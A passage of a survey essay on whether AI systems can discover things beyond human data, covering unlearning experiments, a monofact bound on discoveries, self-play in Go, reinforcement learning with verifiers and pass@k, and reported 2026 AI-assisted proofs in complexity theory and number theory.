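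Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. By a programming website's difficulty ratings, they recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms and none of the 6 harder ones. The easier one they missed was Moore's vote, which takes only a few lines of code. The program keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it does not, and switches candidates when the counter reaches zero. Gemma's difficulty with both Moore's vote and Strassen's method was in coming up with the idea, since it could usually write the program once it had one.

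Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent, because the models probably kept some knowledge of the algorithms. The task also helped the models by telling them that a fast method existed and how fast it was. But the rates could be too low, because the first step penalized a model for revealing the algorithm and may also have taught it to avoid the idea when it began to rediscover it. The good results with step-by-step hints are evidence against serious damage of this kind, but they don't rule it out, because a model that copies a described method has less to work out.

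In a milder version of the test, the researchers left the models unchanged and only prevented them from writing the tokens of the algorithm's name. Success rates still fell by 19 to 39 per cent. The name apparently helped the models recall the method, although blocking tokens can disrupt reasoning in other ways.

Without feedback, the models wrote less after each failure and often gave up. Comments from a second copy of the model kept them working and raised their success rates, but did not lead them to any algorithm they had not found before.

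The results for the harder algorithms fit the claim that a model can't form an idea that its text lacks, but those for the easier ones count against it, unless the models succeeded by remembering what they had supposedly forgotten. The study didn't compare the models with people, and most programmers who had never heard of Strassen's method would not invent it either. It also doesn't show what much larger models could do, since the largest model made to forget an algorithm had 12 billion parameters.

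### Judging theories under false names

Recognizing a good theory should be easier than inventing one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of recognition with a 20-billion-parameter open model. The model read two proposals and had to identify the reinterpretation, the one that makes the same predictions with fewer theoretical assumptions. Special relativity did this by dropping the ether, the medium that Lorentz and others thought carried light.

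The test used three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, with 12 trials of each. Each episode appeared in three versions, one with the real names, one with every name replaced, and one with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each proposal fitted the data. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Episode | Real names (%) | Names replaced (%) | Names replaced, no statistics (%) |
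|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| The two invented episodes | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All five | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The model did well when given real names but no better than chance without them. Relativity was the exception, because its characteristic formula is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that, at least in these five cases, the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

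The invented episodes don't fit this explanation well. No history book describes them, yet the model got 83 per cent right with the original names and only 25 per cent with replacements. Familiar words may make it easier to understand what a theory claims, as they do for people. The test shows that the model's judgement was fragile, but it included too few episodes to show how much of the problem came from a lack of memories to draw on.

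### A limit from facts that appear once

These experiments each concern a particular discovery, but Uzunoglu and colleagues derived a general limit on how often a model's statements can be discoveries. They used a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample.

Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 butterflies, and 40 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. If we set one record aside at random, the chance that its species is absent from the other 999 is 40 in 1,000. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to an unrecorded species is therefore about 4 per cent. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The same calculation, applied to statements in training data, estimates how often the next true statement will be missing from that data. Uzunoglu and colleagues use the term "monofact" for a statement that appears exactly once.

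In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the missing mass to explain why language models make things up. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur, and such a model gives unseen statements a total probability of about the missing mass. They assumed that, given the data, every unseen statement was equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly every new statement the model wrote would be false. Under that assumption, no learning method could make discoveries except by extraordinary luck.

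Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the assumption. They supposed that the data makes some unseen statements plausible, and called these the frontier. An untested compound that resembles several known ones might be on it, while a random string of elements would not. Each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. They then proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the expected share of a model's statements that are discoveries is

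at most β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)), and

at least α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N)).

Here μ is the number of monofacts divided by N, the number of documents, and c is the model's calibration error. The share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier is ρ. The number m measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber truths there, and its term is negligible when m is large.

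For a million documents with μ = 0.2, c = 0.05, ρ = 0.4, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.5 × 0.254, or about 12.7 per cent, and the lower limit is 0.06 × 0.145, or about 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure α and β for a real science. The theory also implies that a model can't make discoveries without making mistakes. With these numbers, it would produce between one and nine false frontier statements for every true one.

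### Testing the limit on materials and DNA

To test the theory, the researchers trained models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each model received the elements in a material, the desired properties and the crystal structure with the composition hidden, and had to write the exact formula. The training sets were equal in size but differed in the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once.

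As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, one model's success rate within 16 attempts rose from 21.3 to 27.8 per cent. When the model was not given the crystal structure, which reveals much about the answer, its success rate rose from 13.9 to 20.6 per cent. Success also rose steadily in a second task, where the model had to find a single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given level of gene activity.

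Letting the models reason for longer raised their scores, but the trend remained. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the trend. That fits the theory, because repetition made the models' confidence less accurate for the sets with the most one-off examples. It also suggests that repeating scarce text has a downside that may not show up in the loss.

The materials experiment is less closely connected to the theorem than it appears. A monofact is a single statement in the theorem but a combination of elements in the experiment. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a data set with one example of each contains no monofacts by the experiment's definition, although each formula appears only once. The model also succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time when the share of monofacts was zero, so most of its ability must have come from elsewhere, including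 its pretraining, which the experiment did not vary.

The theorem also assumes that each document contains one statement and that all the statements are true, but human text meets neither assumption. A false claim that appears once would count as a monofact and raise the estimate of how much truth remains to be found.

More text about the same facts lowers the largest possible share of discoveries in a model's output, which is awkward for the data-quantity hypothesis. Similarly, if the naturalist keeps returning to the same meadow, fewer and fewer of the species in the notes will have appeared only once, and the chance of finding a new one will fall. Text about new subjects can raise the largest possible share of discoveries. Extra text might also make a model better at judging which frontier statements are true, but the monofact rate does not measure that.

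The theorem does not include who or what recorded a fact, so it does not directly support the provenance hypothesis. Instruments could still have an advantage if their records contain less repetition than what people write. Relevance also matters. Adding DNA examples to the materials examples tended to improve results on materials when more of the DNA examples were one-offs. A model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, regardless of how many of its examples were one-offs.

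### Can a model invent a premise?

A discovery on the frontier is one that existing data already makes plausible. Zahavy argues that general relativity was not one. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from premises, and abduction proposes an explanation and may introduce a new premise. He says language models can do induction and deduction but not abduction.

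His argument against induction is that Newton's law of gravity left almost nothing to correct, since it fitted nearly every observation. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had little error to push it toward a new theory.

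Zahavy thinks a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly have deduced the equations, and might even have avoided the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but abandoned them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

Zahavy thinks a model could not supply assumptions like Einstein's. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Everything the physicist lets go of falls to the floor at the same rate, just as it would under gravity. Einstein concluded that, locally, acceleration and gravity are the same thing. In Zahavy's view, this depended on knowing what falling and weight feel like. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

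Nearly everyone knows what weight feels like, but almost nobody drew Einstein's conclusion, so the feeling can't have been enough. It may not have been necessary either. The fact that all bodies fall at the same rate had been in print for centuries, and Zahavy conveys the thought experiment to his readers in a few sentences. Einstein added a new interpretation of that fact. He had both physical experience and books to draw on, so his example can't show which of them a model would need.

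The argument from missing errors also counts against the proposed remedy. A simulated world that obeys Newton's law would contain no more evidence against Newton than the libraries of 1907 did. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues, which Zahavy cites against induction, was trained on positions in space, not text, yet it did not find a law of gravity.

Some ideas in physics began without any sensory picture. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists four ideas in particle physics that theorists introduced to make their equations consistent. One was the charm quark, which they proposed to cancel out certain reactions that the theory would otherwise have allowed. Experimenters found evidence for it only later. These ideas were new premises, and theorists invented them because of problems in mathematics that a language model can read. However, the same paper surveyed 14 automated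 discovery systems and found none that could take a theory that already fits and return a simpler one with the same predictions. This supports Zahavy's view that existing systems have a real gap in inventing premises, though not his explanation for it.

Zahavy also describes ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of abduction. By his definition, a language model that solves one of these puzzles has made an abductive leap. That leaves the narrower claim that models can't make leaps that depend on physical intuition.

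Even that claim is hard to test unless someone decides in advance what counts as a new premise. The models that recovered Dijkstra's algorithm had a fixed goal, so Zahavy could classify their success as deduction, and he could do the same with the theorems AI systems proved in 2026. If he can classify every success as deduction after the fact, no result could count against his claim.

The 1911 cut-off has a similar problem. Einstein had his idea about falling in 1907 and published it in a review article that year, so training text up to 1911 might already contain the crucial premise. The model would then have to do what Einstein did between 1912 and 1915, largely finding equations that fitted his assumptions, and Zahavy already accepts that a model could plausibly do that. To test whether a model could come up with the premise itself, researchers would need a cut-off before 1907. They would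 also need German text, because Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German, while talkie and GPT-1905 learned mainly from English.

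## Learning from reward instead of human examples

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison between learning from people and learning without them. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

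### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates which side will win. It starts with random weights and improves in a loop.

1. Before each move, a search program uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually finds a stronger move than the network's own first choice, because it has looked at what happens next.
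2. The program plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it chooses moves more like the search and predicts the winner more accurately.
4. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. The older version had learned partly from human games, but it also had different networks and a different search, so the match doesn't show how much the human games mattered.

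Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-play network. It also played better at first, but the self-play network beat it within the first 24 hours of training and went on to become much stronger.

AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, chose the same move as professionals about half the time. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations they had not known. It learned in a different order from people, though. Beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Evidently, a program with enough practice can rediscover much of what people know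 about Go from the rules alone.

These results cover three of the four cells of the experiment with logbooks and tide gauges, leaving out a larger set of human games. A small amount of self-play gave worse results than the human games, and a large amount gave much better ones. Amateurs played the KGS games, though, and a network trained on professional games might have played better. The self-play network also learned the conclusions of a long search instead of the moves people had made, so part of the gain came from the computation that went into each example.

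Even with the same non-human data, the program's strength depended heavily on the design of its network. The researchers trained networks of several designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games.

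### Why the test was clean

Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it exactly and work out who won, which makes the rules a perfect verifier. Generating games takes only computing time, and in self-play the opponent is always equally strong. According to Silver and colleagues, the only other things they supplied were the legal moves, the method for scoring a finished game, a network that took the board as a grid, and the fact that rotated and reflected positions are equivalent.

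*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. Chess programs were already superhuman, but experts had tuned them closely to the game. According to Silver and Sutton, the resulting program, AlphaZero, found new strategies that changed how people play.

Few other subjects have all these advantages. A drug trial may take years to produce one result, and no program can check whether a history of the French Revolution is right. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the methods that mastered games did not extend to open-ended problems whose rewards are hard to define. Language models trained on human text could at least attempt such problems, so researchers largely turned to them instead.

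### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. They argue that an agent's data has to improve as the agent does, and that an agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data. An agent that acts in the world, however, meets new situations as its abilities grow.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action rather than from someone's opinion of it beforehand. For example, if an assistant suggests a cake recipe, an expert could grade the recipe by reading it, or people could bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. Both grades come from people, but only the second depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton therefore accept that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They object to people judging actions in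 advance, which they think puts a hard limit on performance because an agent can't discover a strategy that its graders fail to appreciate.

Human graders probably limit an agent less than this argument suggests. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it, so graders can reward good work that they could not have produced, as long as they can recognize it. The argument is stronger where even experts recognize a good idea only after trying it, as with an unusual drug or an opening move that looks like a mistake.

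Sutton repeated this argument at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. According to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, he said that training on static human data had reached its limit. He also argued that language models have no goals or rewards, so they can't judge whether their behaviour is good or their statements are true. This describes a base model well, but by 2026 developers were routinely training language models with rewards. Sutton's own evidence included AlphaProof, which had started from human proofs.

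Sutton and Silver have since founded separate companies. Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they called synthetic data "a big mistake" and argued that the world is far more complex than any simulator. By contrast, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion on the argument that agents can make discoveries by acting inside simulated worlds, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. If Sutton and Javed are right, such agents could be limited by their simulators just as language models might be limited by human text.

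Silver has described his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). In September 2026 his company was ten months old and had no product. Its only publication seems to be a blog post in which Silver called the project his life's work and promised to give away any money he makes from it (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). The company has apparently published no research, so the evidence about learning from reward still comes from games and language models.

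### Training a language model with a verifier

Most experiments on language models use mathematics or programming, where a verifier can check the result. A common method, called GRPO, works as follows.

1. The program takes a problem with a known answer, and the model writes several attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. The verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
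3. The program compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, by calculating

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The adjusted model writes new attempts at the next problems.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

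But if all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on the problems the model most needs to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will contain a right answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

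AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game because one side wins at Go even when both play randomly. A language model with random weights would practically never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Training on human text gets it to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Because training needs occasional successes, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, and its attempts are independent, then

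pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

for that problem, and the score on a test is the average over its problems. With p = 0.02, the model has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in one attempt, 15 per cent in eight and 99 per cent in 256.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model solves 40 half the time, another 40 only 2 per cent of the time, and the last 20 never. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the 40 easier problems and 20 of the 2 per cent problems 90 per cent of the time, but it no longer solves the other 20 of the 2 per cent problems.

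| Attempts allowed | Base model (per cent solved) | After reinforcement learning (per cent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 54.0 |
| 8 | 45.8 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| 256 | 79.8 | 60.0 |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem. But when each gets 256 attempts and there is a way to check the answers, the base model solves more problems, so training has made the model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

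Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern by comparing real models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts steadily fell.

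With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The programming results are similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

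*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. In repeated attempts, the model from before reinforcement learning solved an average of 23.5 per cent of these problems on a single attempt, 78 per cent within eight attempts, and all 29 within 64. For these problems at least, reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

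### Whether training can reach further

A base model gives every token some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a problem is "beyond" a base model therefore depends on how many attempts the model is allowed.

This matters most for long solutions. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model has a 10 per cent chance of choosing each one correctly. Its chance of getting all 20 right is one in 10²⁰, too low for any laboratory to find the proof by sampling. If practice on shorter proofs raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the long proof about 12 per cent of the time. For every practical purpose the proof is new to the model, although the base model could already produce each step.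 A test on short problems would miss this effect, because the base model can solve those with enough attempts.

Go also shows why the results of one round of training are a poor guide to the results of many. In each round, AlphaGo Zero's network only learned to choose moves that its own search had already found. Repeated over millions of games, this took it from random play to moves that no professional had considered. But repetition alone is not enough, because the language models that Yue and colleagues studied became narrower as training went on. AlphaGo Zero's search was designed to try moves that the network rated as unlikely, and the usual method of training language models has no equivalent.

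Other experiments are more favourable to reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mostly taught the model to format its answers as the marking program required. When training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even under lenient marking. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

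Their own experiment tested the effect of outside help on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. In the alternative method, each of three rounds started by finding problems at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to about 20 of them, and reinforcement learning followed on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised the score by 9.8 points over the base models. The method changed both the examples and the choice of practice problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But the result fits the explanation that ordinary training stalls where a model has no successes to learn from.

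Yue and colleagues had found something similar with distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is some evidence against the provenance hypothesis, because text from another language model extended the range of problems the smaller model could solve, while reward from a verifier, which is largely independent of people, did not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so its solutions may have carried reasoning that a verifier had helped to select.

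Models that use tools may have more to gain, because each action brings back information that was not in their training data. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models 64 attempts at each task, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. In one category, the base model solved 77 per cent of tasks, a model trained by imitation 73 per cent and a model trained by reinforcement learning 81 per cent. The reinforcement learning model solved five problems that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. If training had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On pure mathematics, which was not part of the training, both models solved 84 problems.

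Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 90 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts up to 32. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who often saw the base model overtake the trained one only at higher numbers of attempts. On an easier test, reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 per cent of answers and formatting errors from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent, which counts against the idea that training mainly fixes the format.

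None of this has settled the dispute. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review from February, describes an emerging view that training mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from October, still calls the question debated. According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions can be enough to change the result, as in the 20-step proof, where one wrong choice makes the later steps wrong too.

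The experiments also mostly use small models and far less training than leading developers can do. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and interaction with an environment might change the result. Their finding is good evidence about the methods of early 2025 but a weak basis for predicting what the largest systems can do.

### Problems that a system sets itself

AlphaGo Zero produced its own training positions by playing, and they became harder as it improved. A language model can do something similar with computer code. The model writes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program and records the output, and the model then predicts that output without running the program. The computer supplies the right answer, so neither the problem nor the solution needs a human author. Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, works this way.

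Problems have to be the right difficulty, because if the model solves a problem every time or never, all its attempts get the same reward and it learns nothing. In Go, playing an equally strong opponent automatically provides the right difficulty. A model that writes its own problems needs an incentive to write ones it solves only some of the time.

It is harder to guarantee that the problems a model sets itself are relevant. A model could generate any number of puzzles about rearranging lists and become excellent at them without getting better at anything people need. It also learned what a program is, and which programs are worth writing, from human text, so its own problems may stay close to those that people have already set. And while a computer can check what a program does, it can't check whether a new alloy will crack in the cold.

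### What people still supply

The pretrained model is the largest human contribution to these systems. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base model's abilities largely determined what reinforcement learning could achieve. Even when the verifier contains no information about people, a language model's early attempts come from what it learned from human text.

People also choose the tasks. Cai and colleagues trained on existing collections of mathematics problems, as most such studies do. Somebody has already solved these problems, so a verifier that compares a model's answer with the stored one can reward new reasoning but not a new result. A proof checker or a game's rules can reward both.

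Many graders rely indirectly on human judgement. Conversation has no verifier, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. Yin and colleagues compared verifiers with reward models, using the same training method and the same number of problems. When a 4-billion-parameter model practised on mathematics problems, its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 79.8 per cent with a verifier and to 78.8 per cent with a reward model. A model that practised only on ordinary chat requests, and whose reward model never saw a reference answer, reached 79.2 per cent.

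At this level of mathematics, the human origin of the grades made almost no difference. That doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, because a reward model built on human preferences can easily tell good school or competition mathematics from bad. The limit they describe would matter only for a model that had become more capable than its graders. But the result shows that a system can gain a great deal from rewards based entirely on human judgement. Imitation did worse on the same test, where training on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered the model's score to 65.8 per cent, although its score on harder competition problems rose.

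Finally, developers buy demonstrations from experts. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who draft market research. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, explain their reasoning, and write grading criteria. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

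Patel says developers pay people to show a model how to start because reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's first attempts are good. He is a commentator, not a developer, and he gives no measurements of how much the demonstrations contribute. But his account agrees with the experiment by Cai and colleagues, where a few worked solutions were associated with a large gain on problems that had previously produced no reward.

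### Human beginnings and human limits

AlphaGo Master shows that a system can start from human examples and still surpass human level. It used the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Learning from human games may have hurt Master's play, but either its hand-designed descriptions of the board or its older way of evaluating positions could also explain the defeat.

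Master's success shows that a system that starts from human examples can surpass people, but not that it can do so by learning from those examples alone, because Master also played against itself. Suppose a base language model solves 20 per cent of a set of research problems, people solve 50 per cent, and reinforcement learning raises the model's score to 80 per cent. That would refute the belief that human text holds the whole system below 50 per cent, but not the belief that pretraining alone can never get past 50, since the base model solved only 20. The mathematical results of 2026 that came from models trained with rewards don't refute this belief about pretraining either. To refute it, a developer would have to improve the base model with more human text, without rewards or checked solutions, and find that it solved more than 50 per cent.

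## What deployed systems show

The mathematical results of 2026 give an idea of what happens when a leading laboratory combines human text, rewards, answer checking and enormous computing power, which small models and board games can't show. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Several of the most important results came from models that the laboratories had not released.

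### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each variable is either true or false, and the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations. A good program doesn't have to try them all, but according to the hypothesis its running time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(εn), where n is the number of variables and ε is some fixed positive number.

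In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that refutes this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where c is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n gives the exponent per variable, which the hypothesis says can't fall below ε. The table uses logarithms to base 2 and sets c to 1.

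| Number of variables | Exponent per variable |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |

The exponent eventually drops below any fixed ε, but extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains why. The algorithm works on a network in levels, and each level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which is how the √(log n) in the formula arises. By the same paper's estimate, algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. The algorithm also doesn't contradict a conjecture from 1990, which rules out only much faster algorithms, such as one that takes 2^(n^0.9) steps. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the newer hypothesis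 still hold under the 1990 conjecture in a slightly weaker form.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how its version came about. An internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Fourteen million tokens is about 11 million words, or more than a hundred long books. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October and published both a manuscript and a version for the proof checker Lean, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

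Many of the techniques were already published. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including several on tensor networks, which break a huge calculation into small linked tables, and others on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In 2024, one of the cited works, by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski, connected a conjecture about tensors with the difficulty of another well-known problem. Because people helped with the presentation, we can't tell from the bibliography which of these works the model used. The suspicion that the hypothesis was false wasn't new either. Ryan Williams of MIT told AFP that he was on record as a prominent sceptic and felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

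People had supplied the question, the doubt and many of the tools, but for 27 years nobody had put them together. Two laboratories then did so in the same month, with the same running time. This suggests that any strong enough system that had read the literature could have done it, although the two companies' training methods may also be alike. A simpler refutation followed within another month, and Cook (2026) describes it as elementary in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, but a lack of advanced theory does not seem to have been the obstacle.

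### A proof no mathematician had checked

In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a conjecture about two similar calculations, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 by 13 square, each is a sum of more than six billion products, but a shortcut that students learn finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, or more exactly that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the square. The conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP, after the two classes of problem it separates.

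An internal Claude model proved the conjecture in November 2026. The 70-page paper credits the model as its author, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI also released a proof, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered both proofs in December.

Anthropic published the proof with documentation stating that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean had checked the proof, as had a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. This matters for the argument about human graders because nobody's opinion of the reasoning decided whether the proof passed. People only wrote the rules of logic into the checker and chose the statement to prove.

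### The Riemann hypothesis and its human guide

People did more to guide the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and it limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate.

Earlier in 2026 an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic noted that the work drew on decades of research by mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

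Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert.

The approach comes from Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. The argument relies on counting some zeros several times, and it was hard to see what the equivalent would be for whole numbers. Alpöge explained in his announcement, which thezvi quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that a chain of theta lifts could imitate this repeated counting. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using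 √X lifts for a sum with X terms, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this idea would astonish other mathematicians.

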